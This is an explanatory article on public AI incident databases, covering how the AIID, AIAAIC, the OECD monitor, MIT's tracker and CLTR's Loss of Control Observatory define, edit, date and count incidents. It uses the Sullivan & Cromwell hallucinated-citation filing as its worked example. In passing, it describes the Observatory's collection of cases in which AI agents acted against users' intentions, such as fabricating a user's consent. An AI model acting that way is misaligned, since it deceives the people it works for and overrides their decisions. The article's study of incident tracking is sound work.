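# AI incident databases, developer response rates and trust scores

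## What AI incident databases are and who keeps them

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Editors or software compile the records, mostly from news reports. Researchers, companies and governments consult them to learn what has gone wrong with a given kind of system. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is the source of several widely quoted yearly incident counts.

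Incident 1695 in the AIID is a typical record. An Australian patient agreed to let an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes it up) transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The scribe reportedly added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The Australian broadcaster ABC ran the story in August 2026, and in September the case appeared on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

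*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editors' own manual, defines an AI incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. It defines a report as one source document about that event, such as a news article or a court filing. The ABC story is a report, and if the patient sued, the court papers would become a second report on Incident 1695 rather than start a new record. In the guide's terms, the developer is the person or organisation that built, trained or supplied the system, here the firm behind the scribe. The deployer is whoever chose, operated or used it where the harm occurred, here the medical practice.

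The editors use "alleged" because they record public allegations and do not rule on every factual claim themselves. A system is "implicated" if it played an important part in the chain of events. Atherton and McGregor warn that being implicated does not prove a technical defect, unlawful conduct by the developer or sole responsibility.

Near harm occurs when events could easily have caused harm but something outside the system stopped them. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked. An issue is a hazard or weakness that nobody has yet tied to a harmful event. If a paper shows that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack, that vulnerability is an issue until somebody uses the attack to cause harm.

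Other bodies define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). It defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, which restates similar definitions, counts near misses as hazards. If a bank employee stopped a customer from sending money to a fraudster using a cloned voice, the AIID's editors would file that as an incident, while Globaia's scheme would class it as a hazard.

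### How the AIID grew

The database began in 2018 as what its founder calls "a humble spreadsheet". In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, McGregor (2026) went through the possible names for its entries. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" left out intended harms. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" did not describe events, and words like "crashes" or "recalls" were too specific. That left "incidents", so the database now includes both a deepfake scam and a robotaxi collision.

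Other people were also keeping lists at the time, on Google Docs and GitHub. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced the database, McGregor (2021) complained that anyone checking for a relevant failure had to page through links, and that each list reflected one person's view. Several list-keepers, including Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall, Charlie Pownall and Roman Yampolskiy, gave their material to the initial dataset, according to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, sponsored the project, which opened to the public in November 2020. The Partnership's board seats are split between companies and civil-society groups.

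Around that time the collection held 77 incidents and 1,174 articles, or about fifteen articles per incident, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. By 2024 it held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The early set drew heavily on famous cases with extensive coverage, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which had 18 reports under one incident number. The later set includes many events that only one or two outlets covered.

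The project got its own organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, in 2022. The AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022) announced it along with a fivefold increase in funding. The AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) reports that the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, joined as a partner in 2024. The operation is still very small. The AI Incident Database lists a board of three voting members and two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, about half of all the incident numbers issued, and the next named contributor with 93.

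In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and rising hosting bills, and invited sponsorship from firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Sponsors' benefits would include direct input into the database's development. People who rely on the AIID therefore have reason to check who funds it, although the offer is not evidence of bias in the records.

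### The aviation model

The purpose of the AIID comes from air travel, where investigators work out why an aircraft failed, a shared database stores their findings, and the industry changes its equipment and training to prevent the same failure from recurring. McGregor's example is the US National Transportation Safety Board's database, which users can search by location, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, and which includes the full report once an investigation ends. He says that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and he partly credits the industry's practice of studying its own failures. The figure does not separate the effect of shared records from that of better aircraft and training.

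Aviation uses the word "incident" more narrowly than the AIID, which also counts accidents as incidents. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns them, it is an accident.

A second model for the AIID came from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns a permanent number to each publicly disclosed software weakness, and had assigned more than 141,000 by 2020. Like AIID incident numbers, CVE numbers let researchers and companies be sure they are discussing the same case, and let other people build severity ratings and tools on top of them.

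McGregor intended the database for people such as product managers and risk officers. A product manager designing recommendations for children would find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation would find the case of a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The officer could not eliminate such errors but could at least have the product label the text as a machine translation.

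The analogy with aviation fits sharing incidents better than investigating them. Aviation investigators have flight data and expert examinations, while AIID editors have only what journalists, courts, regulators and companies made public, and often nobody has established why the system failed. Aircraft also operate in a well-defined setting, whereas AI can be used in any setting, as McGregor conceded from the start. In his 2026 talk, he added that companies need to catalogue their accidents to make better products, but the same records bear on product liability, which makes collecting them politically difficult.

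### The other collections

AIAAIC is an independent public-interest project with a broader scope than the AIID. It says its repository covers incidents and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation, so entries can include public disputes over algorithms as well as injuries.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* works at a much larger scale because software selects the entries. It takes news articles from the Event Registry service, groups articles about the same event into one entry, and labels the entry an incident or a hazard, with a machine-written justification. The OECD still marks the monitor as a beta version and reasonably describes it as a monitor of "media discourse".

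The MIT AI Incident Tracker draws all its incidents from the AIID. It uses a large language model to sort them by risk, cause, type of harm and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. The Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether a model can classify incidents as consistently as a person. The Initiative has not yet completed a systematic validation and asks users to treat the patterns in the data as indicative.

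The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs the newest of these collections, the Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory searches posts on X in which people share transcripts of their chatbot conversations or command-line sessions with AI agents. It looks for cases where a system acted against its user's intentions, for instance by fabricating the user's consent. Newspapers probably report few of these cases.

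| Collection | Keeper | Source of material | Unit counted | Selection | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Responsible AI Collaborative | News articles, court filings and other public documents; anyone can submit | Incident, including near harm | Human editors | Numbers up to 1697 (21 September 2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC | Public sources, chiefly the press | Incident or controversy | Human editors | No confirmed current total |
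| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | News articles via Event Registry | Incident or hazard | Automated | About 19,533 (1 December 2026) |
| AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | AIID records | AIID incident | AIID editors select; a language model classifies | 1,600 (November 2026) |
| Loss of Control Observatory | CLTR | Transcripts posted on X | Case of a system acting against its user's intentions | At least partly automated | 1,664 (August 2026, second-hand figure) |

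### Current totals, and why they do not add up

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% rise in recorded incidents. The newest AIID record on 21 September 2026 was number 1697. The database holds slightly fewer incidents than that because editors retire one of the two numbers when they merge duplicate records.

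The magazine Voice&Data reported a different figure for 2025, 346 incidents, from an analysis of the AIID that the news site Cybernews made in January 2026. Nobody seems to have published an explanation for the difference of 16, but timing would account for it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes beside its chart that editors keep adding incidents to past years. A later copy of the database therefore gives a higher count for the same year. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 records added to the AIID between May and July 2026, and at least 37 of them have an incident date in 2025. If Stanford counted by incident date, the total for 2025 had reached roughly 400 by August 2026. A yearly count from the AIID therefore needs to include the date the database was copied.

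The OECD's monthly figures need similar care. Press coverage of the AI Index reports a peak of 435 incidents in one month, which Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* places at the start of 2026 and AI News in January. But the monitor's running total rose from about 17,991, when its newest entry was dated 29 September 2026 (OECD), to about 19,533, when its newest entry was dated 1 December (OECD). That is about 1,540 more entries in nine weeks, or over 700 a month. The monitor may since have passed its January peak, or the 435 may exclude hazards, which the running total includes.

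The evidence for the Observatory is thinner. An unsigned web summary, 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, cites CLTR as recording 306 incidents in July 2026 and 1,664 in all by August. The larger number is a running total that appears to start in October 2025, though people sometimes quote it as the total for 2026.

These totals can't be meaningfully added because the databases overlap. The MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents are the AIID's own records. The AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD all draw on press reports, so a widely reported event can appear in all three.

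The databases also differ in what they count. In November 2026 the OECD's software labelled a survey as an incident because it found that employers had asked back 19.1% of the US workers they replaced with AI. Under the AIID's rules, a survey that identifies no particular event is an issue, not an incident. The hazards the OECD listed that month included Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data-centre components and Norway's restrictions on new data centres. Neither describes the kind of harmful or nearly harmful event that AIID editors look for. The Observatory counts cases of an AI system disobeying, whether or not anyone was hurt.

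Some people who compile these records also note whether the developer or deployer allegedly responsible for an incident has made a public statement about it (an official response). A response rate is the share of recorded incidents in a stated set that have an official response, under a stated definition of response. A trust score is a single number or grade for a company or system that combines several indicators, such as its incidents and its responses to them.

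## Turning a news report into an incident record

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, the firm on the other side, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge on 18 April. It admitted that some of the errors were hallucinations, false material that a generative AI tool had presented as real. Press coverage began on 21 April.

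The case is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and Atherton and McGregor discuss it several times in version 2 of their editorial guide, dated 1 October 2026. It required a decision at nearly every step of the AIID's procedure.

### Entering the source and searching for the event

An AIID editor first enters the source as a report, with its published title, author, date and full text. Under Version 2, this step is meant to preserve evidence, so editors remove adverts and menus but may not paraphrase or tidy the story. The editor then creates or updates the incident that the report supports.

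The editor checks whether the event already has an incident number. The guide lists things to search, including incident summaries, company names, system names, places, case names and distinctive phrases. A search for "Prince Group", the name in some of the press coverage, could miss a record that used only "Prince Global Holdings". Editors can also search a downloaded copy of the database, but it may lag behind the live site. An editor who can't tell whether the event is new keeps the report and asks for a review.

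A new record also needs a baseline report, the source that first establishes the event. Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing or regulator's notice, if ordinary readers can obtain and understand it. Their next choices are independent journalism, specialist or local sources with unique facts, and first-hand social media posts. Editors choose the earliest free-to-read source among those of similar quality.

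Primary documents can be self-serving, because institutions tend to protect themselves when they describe their own failures. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter is good evidence that the motion contained AI errors, since the firm had no reason to invent them, but it is weaker evidence about who was at fault. Incident 1558 has reports from Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, and its notes link to a court document dated 18 April, the same date as the letter.

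### The five-question test

A new incident has to pass five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help cause the event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Filing one motion on one day is a specific event, whereas an article about lawyers' growing use of chatbots would describe only a trend. A source must also establish that AI was involved, though not which product, and the firm's admission does so here. This is harder when people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, because a detection tool's result may not be enough for an editor to state as fact that AI generated it.

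The guide uses a "but-for" test to decide causation. If the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, the event is not an AI incident. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation of an invented case passes the test, because a lawyer working from a law library would be unlikely to cite a case that does not exist. Some of the firm's misquotations might not pass, since lawyers misquoted statutes long before they had AI and the firm attributed only some of its errors to AI.

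The guide's example of a failure is a company that collects employee data for its AI programme and exposes the data because ordinary access controls were badly set. The exposure harms the employees, but no AI component caused it.

The test would let in too much if it were applied loosely. For example, the AIAAIC repository has an entry on smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which a loose reading could include because without AI there would be no data centre and no smog. Agarwal and Nene (2025) object in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that this is not an AI incident, because no AI application produced the smog. The AIID's test would also exclude it, because it concerns the system's actions, outputs, omissions and delegated authority. The entry may still be proper under AIAAIC's own rules,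 since AIAAIC also collects controversies.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* acknowledges that the answer to any but-for test is partly a guess, because nobody can rerun the event without the AI system. The word "probably" lets editors decide anyway, but two careful editors can still disagree.

The threshold for harm is low. A corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation can qualify. Ordinary inconvenience doesn't qualify, even when it affects many people. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage do not make it an incident unless the outage had a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, opposing counsel had to identify the errors and the court had to deal with a corrected motion. If a colleague had caught the fake citation in a private draft, the AIID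 would normally have treated it as a product error or an issue.

The near-harm rule separates outside interventions, such as a worker cutting a robot's power, from built-in safeguards, such as the robot's own shutdown. This distinction is harder to apply to people, because the guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and workflows. A colleague who checks citations before filing therefore looks like a built-in safeguard, which fits the guide's treatment of private drafts. By the same reasoning, a safety driver who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car would also be a safeguard, but a separate rule avoids that result by ordinarily counting unsafe manoeuvres by automated vehicles as incidents. Anyone adapting the guide for another field, such as surgery or warehouse work, would need to decide what counts as part of the system before counting near harms.

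The last question requires at least one source with evidence that the essential event happened. Some uncertainty is acceptable if the editor can describe it without speculating.

### New incident, issue, variant or additional report

A source that fails the test may still be worth keeping as an issue. The AIID added this category because unsuitable submissions had built up in its review queue, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. One described a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy. Another described researchers who fooled image-recognition software by slightly altering street signs. Neither story identified anyone the system had harmed.

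The same paper introduced the variant, a separate event that repeats a known incident. Under version 2, a variant should normally involve the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor and his co-authors expected generative AI to produce incidents faster than editors could write them up individually. They also hoped to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use for safety testing. Members of the public can submit variants that no news outlet has covered.

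Many lawyers had filed AI-generated citations before Sullivan & Cromwell did, but the record names no AI product, so an editor can't show that the same system was involved. In such cases, the guide's preferred option is a new incident rather than a variant, with a "related incident" link where useful.

This choice affects the totals because the AIID groups variants under the first reported incident. Ten similar failures by a named chatbot could share one incident number, while ten by unidentified tools would get ten. Editors can reduce this effect by giving a similar failure its own number when grouping would hide distinct actors, places or consequences.

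Most later coverage doesn't create a variant or a new incident. The *Guardian* article about Sullivan & Cromwell describes the same motion as the Reuters story, so it became another report on Incident 1558. A further article would be worth adding if it had new facts, such as the name of the AI tool, but not if it only rewrote the Reuters story.

If the judge later fined the firm, the fine would also belong to Incident 1558, because it would result from the same filing. Such consequences can come more than a year after a filing, as they did in another New York case, the trademark dispute *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. In June 2025, a defence lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his answer contained another false citation, and so did a proposed reply brief. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against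 his client, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

Under the AIID's rules, the three filings could reasonably count as one incident, since the same lawyer made the same kind of error in the same case. The judgment and the fee award would be later developments in that incident. Someone going by headlines could easily count three incidents instead.

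### Choosing the date

An incident has only one date in the database, and editors choose it in this order of preference:

1. The date of the harmful event.
2. In an ongoing episode, the date harm first occurred.
3. In a connected series, the earliest identifiable event.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if nobody can establish when the underlying event took place.
5. The date of the first public report of harm.
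6. The publication date of the baseline report, as a last resort.

Incident 1558 is dated 9 April 2026, the day the firm filed the motion. News stories are less reliable than court documents for such dates. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) put the filing ten days before the apology of 18 April, which would make it 8 April. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, gave 9 April. The guide's example of strong evidence is a court document with the words "filed with the Court on April 9, 2026". Editors should save such a sentence in their research notes.

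A one-day difference in an incident's date rarely matters, but dating it by its consequences instead of the event itself can change the year. In *Flycatcher*, the first false brief dates from 2025 and the sanction from 2026. A chart that mixed the two methods could show a rise in AI errors when courts had only finished dealing with old ones.

### Filling in the record

The AIID's editors write their own title and description rather than copying the press headline. The title should be in the past tense and identify the harm. Under version 2's "cold-reader rule", it should also make sense to someone who has never heard of the case. The description is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters covering the event, the role of AI, the harm and any important immediate response.

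Editors match the wording of an incident record to the evidence. They use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit, and keep the qualifier after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. They state an official finding or an admitted event directly.

| Field | What the editor enters | Incident 1558 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident date | The best date under the order of preference | 9 April 2026 |
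| Title | The event and harm, cautiously worded | "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors" |
| Description | About 500 characters | About 420 characters on the motion, the firm's admission and its remedial work |
| Developer | Whoever built, trained or supplied the system | Generative AI developers |
| Deployer | Whoever chose, operated or used it | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; Andrew G. Dietderich; law firms; lawyers |
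| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | The people or institutions affected | The bankruptcy court; Boies Schiller Flexner; clients of lawyers; insolvency practitioners; court-appointed liquidators; parties in the case |
| Implicated systems | The product or workflow, and its general type | The firm's AI-assisted drafting workflow; AI-assisted legal drafting systems; generative AI systems |
| Editor's notes | Optional clarification or an important document | Link to a court document of 18 April 2026 |

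The live title doesn't need the word "reportedly". The firm admitted the errors, so the guide's rule would allow a direct statement, and the guide's sample title for this case omits it. The extra word does no harm to someone reading the record, but it could mislead a researcher who searches titles for "reportedly" to separate disputed events from admitted ones.

The developer field contains a general class because the record does not identify who made the tool. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer the developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, from a law firm's clients or a product's popularity.

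The guide recommends recording both specific names and general classes when the sources support them. The name "Sullivan & Cromwell LLP" identifies this incident, and the class "law firms" lets a researcher find others like it. For people who were harmed, editors start with a class and add a name only when it helps. An elderly victim of a voice-cloning scam would normally stay anonymous, but a politician targeted by a deepfake might be named.

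The deployer field is more debatable because it names Dietderich, the partner who signed the apology. A lawyer who signs and files a defective brief may properly count as a deployer, but signing an apology does not show that a lawyer used the AI tool or prepared the motion. Legal Cheek reported that the firm had not disclosed which lawyers were responsible. Users of the database should therefore read these fields as allegations about roles, which is how the AIID labels them.

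The record also leaves out information a researcher might want. Agarwal and Nene compared the AIID's structure with AIAAIC's and found that in 2024 the AIID had no fields for the country, the sector, the severity of the harm or the cause of the failure. Other projects have built on the AIID's records by adding some of this information.

### Hard cases, and what version 2 changed

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* described events that are hard to capture in one record. Version 2 settles some of these problems with a rule and leaves others open.

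Some harms have no clear beginning. In the Netherlands, tax authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the relevant parts of the algorithm came into use, and some effects, such as children going into foster care, lasted for years. Version 2 would date the case from the earliest documented harm. That makes it possible to file the case, but a single date doesn't show how long the harm lasted.

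Other events are part of a larger campaign. By 2024 the AIID had records for broad Russian disinformation campaigns and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Version 2 explicitly allows a campaign and one of its events to have separate records if both are useful and well documented. The same news article can support both. Separate records make individual events easier to find, but the number of incidents is therefore not a count of separate harms.

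Harm to society as a whole is harder still to classify. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. According to the 2024 paper, the AIID took a broad view and included such cases. Version 2 is stricter when a source reports only a statistical disparity or aggregate risk, which counts as an issue until someone can identify the underlying events. A bounded deployment that damages a political process or the public's access to reliable information can still count as an incident, so Incident 348 could arguably qualify.

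The clearest change concerns missing information. In 2024 the editors conceded that their core method did not explicitly deal with uncertainty and left it to later classification projects. In one of these, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and record their reasons. Version 2 includes sample wording for cases where AI involvement rests on a source's claim or the developer is unknown. If later reporting undermines the claim of AI involvement, editors may have to reclassify or remove the record.

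According to the 2024 paper, the AIID was expected to align its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but version 2 still uses "issue".

The new rules apply by default to new records and to old ones under active revision, and the guide recommends organised projects to clean up the rest. Older and newer records may therefore follow different conventions. If a researcher finds more incidents involving "AI agent systems", for example, the reason may be that editors only recently began using that label.

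### Collecting and classifying by machine

The OECD's monitor automates most of the work AIID editors do by hand. It uses a platform that scans 150,000 news sources in real time.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method introduced in November 2024. The software first retrieves news events from Event Registry that have AI-related tags, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Both models read Event Registry's summary of each event, so they can miss details that appear only in the full articles. If GPT-4o mini rejects a relevant event, GPT-4o never receives it.

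Software lets the OECD's monitor add entries quickly and in large numbers. It has recently added many times more a month than the AIID. Software also makes it easier to classify old and new entries the same way. The OECD set out to reclassify its entries from before November 2024 with the new method, which would take human editors far longer.

The Sullivan & Cromwell case shows the loss of precision. OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026) is dated 21 April, when the press reported the apology, rather than 9 April. Its machine-written summary refers to "numerous fabricated legal citations", although the firm attributed only some of the errors to AI. The explanation for labelling the event an incident includes the claim that the filing misled opposing counsel, but opposing counsel found the errors, as the summary mentions. The label is still right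 because the court received a defective motion.

The monitor also groups legal cases differently from AIID. OECD's *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) covers several lawyers from California, New Jersey and elsewhere in one entry. Less than three weeks later, the monitor created OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) from more general coverage of the same problem, so the two entries may overlap. An AIID editor would look for the individual filings behind both stories and give each documented filing its own record. The OECD's count can therefore be too low if one story covers many events, or too high if several stories cover the same event.

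MIT's language model has a narrower task, because the AIID's editors have already selected the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* gives each incident a confidence rating and severity scores in ten categories of harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model reads all the reports attached to an incident and checks whether they contain enough information to classify it reliably.

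The main gain is that MIT's tracker covers most of the AI Incident Database. By 2024 human annotators had classified only 214 of the database's 750-odd incidents under a taxonomy of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and 188 under the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy.

MIT has completed only a pilot comparison of the model with human experts, so how often they agree remains uncertain. The confidence rating does not resolve this, because it comes from the same automated process and does not provide an error rate. CSET found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement among its human annotators but did not eliminate it. A useful test would therefore compare how often the model disagrees with people to how often people disagree with each other. Until someone publishes such a test for the current tracker,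 its scores are better for finding records to read than for ranking companies.

### Errors that change the totals

Duplicates arise when an editor misses an existing record or mistakes a later lawsuit for a new event. Automated suggestions don't reliably prevent them. Incident 1558 involved a court filing with false citations, but the three "similar incidents" that the AIID's software listed by textual similarity were defamation by an autocomplete feature, a fatal Tesla crash and hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar. When editors merge duplicate records, the total number of incidents falls.

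Guessing the developer does more damage to a particular company. If an editor had listed OpenAI as the developer in Incident 1558 because many people use ChatGPT, the incident would have counted against OpenAI. If OpenAI then said nothing, it might have seemed to be failing to respond to an incident it may have had no part in.

Editors also used to enter "unknown" as though it were a company. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that in May 2024 "unknown" was the fourth most common deployer in the AIID, with 23 of 657 incidents, behind Tesla, Facebook and Google. Under Version 2, editors should use an informative class such as "scammers" or leave out the unsupported name.

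The AIID keeps people, companies, products and general classes in one list, so an editor can enter a product in the wrong field. For example, an editor might select "ChatGPT" as the developer, when OpenAI is the developer and ChatGPT is the implicated system. A researcher counting OpenAI's incidents would then miss that record.

Merging names can also change a company's total without any new incident. Suppose one spelling of a company's name appears in 12 incidents and another in 5, and 3 incidents use both. After an editor merges the names, the company has 12 + 5 − 3 = 14 incidents. The new total is more accurate, but a chart that had counted only the first spelling would suddenly rise from 12 to 14.

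A mistaken merge is worse, because editors can't undo it through the ordinary interface and repairing it may require work on the underlying database. The AIID's software suggests pairs with similar names, which may be a parent company and its subsidiary or a company and its product. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask researchers who count incidents by company to record the date they accessed or downloaded the data.

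## Which harms the databases miss

Careful editing can correct a duplicate record or a wrong company name, but it can't add a harm that no editor ever heard of. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. McGregor, who founded the AIID, is one of the authors. A harm enters the database only if it passes six filters:

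1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody could notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Their example of a harm the databases would probably miss is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. A rejected applicant sees only the refusal and may not know that software made the decision. The lender has the records but little reason to publish them, and no applicant can afford to pursue the case. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

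A shocking answer from a US chatbot gets into the databases much more easily. The answer goes viral, and the company issues a public statement, which settles whether AI was involved. Discrimination cases that go to court fall in between, because a lawsuit creates a public record but someone must first trace the harm to an algorithm.

### How the filters multiply

The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers, starting with 1,000 dramatic consumer harms and 1,000 quiet administrative harms in a year. It combines the six filters into four stages, and each probability applies only to the harms that passed the previous stage.

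| Stage | Dramatic harms: chance | Dramatic harms: number left | Quiet harms: chance | Quiet harms: number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody recognises an AI failure | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Somebody reports it | 0.8 | 720 | 0.2 | 60 |
| The database picks up the report | 0.7 | 504 | 0.3 | 18 |
| The report fits the database's scope | 0.9 | 454 | 0.9 | 16 |

A dramatic harm is at most four times as likely as a quiet one to get through any single stage, but it is 28 times as likely to end up in the database. As a result, dramatic harms make up 97% of the records, even though they were only half of the harms that occurred.

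Editors can do little about this, because 940 of the 1,000 quiet harms never lead to a report. If they doubled their chance of picking up reports of quiet harms, from 0.3 to 0.6, they would record 32 of these harms instead of 16.

Nobody has measured how likely a given harm is to be recorded, but for some harms a second source gives a rough idea of how much the databases miss. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for investment scams involving deepfakes and found 21 incidents for 2025. That year the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The comparison is loose, since one AIID record can cover many victims and a complaint that mentions AI need not involve a deepfake. But the FBI's figure is also incomplete. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims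 of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

Many harms that the press reports are still missing from the human-edited databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor into one set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, after screening out OECD entries in which no harm had occurred and combining records of the same event. Of these incidents, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor, so the two human-edited collections lacked about two-thirds of the total, although the press had covered them. The true share may be somewhat lower if the merge missed some duplicates.

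### Language, country and company size

AIID reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports downloaded in March 2025. Some contributors use translation tools to cover foreign sources. The OECD's automated monitor has a similar limitation because its news service, Event Registry, detects events in English-language articles, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*.

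In the AIAAIC data that Agarwal and Nene examined, the United States accounted for 424 incidents, or 46.9%. Britain had 6.5% and China 5.9%, although China has about twenty times Britain's population. These shares don't measure the database's bias exactly, because countries also differ in how much AI they use, but it would be unwise to conclude from them that AI causes less harm in China than in Britain.

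Newsrooms also choose which risks to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks across English-language outlets from six countries, and across US outlets with different political leanings. If contributors read mainly newspapers from one country or one political side, the database reflects those newspapers' priorities.

Richards and colleagues found that a "Big Tech" company had developed or deployed the system in 35% of AIID incidents, counting 16 companies, including Tesla and OpenAI. The share was 68% where the same organisation had both built and operated the system. These companies are more newsworthy, but they also have far more users than most, so they would probably have many incidents even if journalists covered every company equally.

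### Submitters and missing names

Mengesha and colleagues report that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by the first half of 2026, and that just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of them, or 84%. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent in hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors.

A few people's interests can affect what the collection seems to show. Seven AIID incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that the focus on police technology may reflect the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. Most contributors submit articles they happened to read, though some use keyword alerts and searches to find incidents.

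The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58 in the 2025 data, is an equally poor guide to how much attention the incident received. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped adding articles when further ones contained nothing new or interesting, or when they ran out of time.

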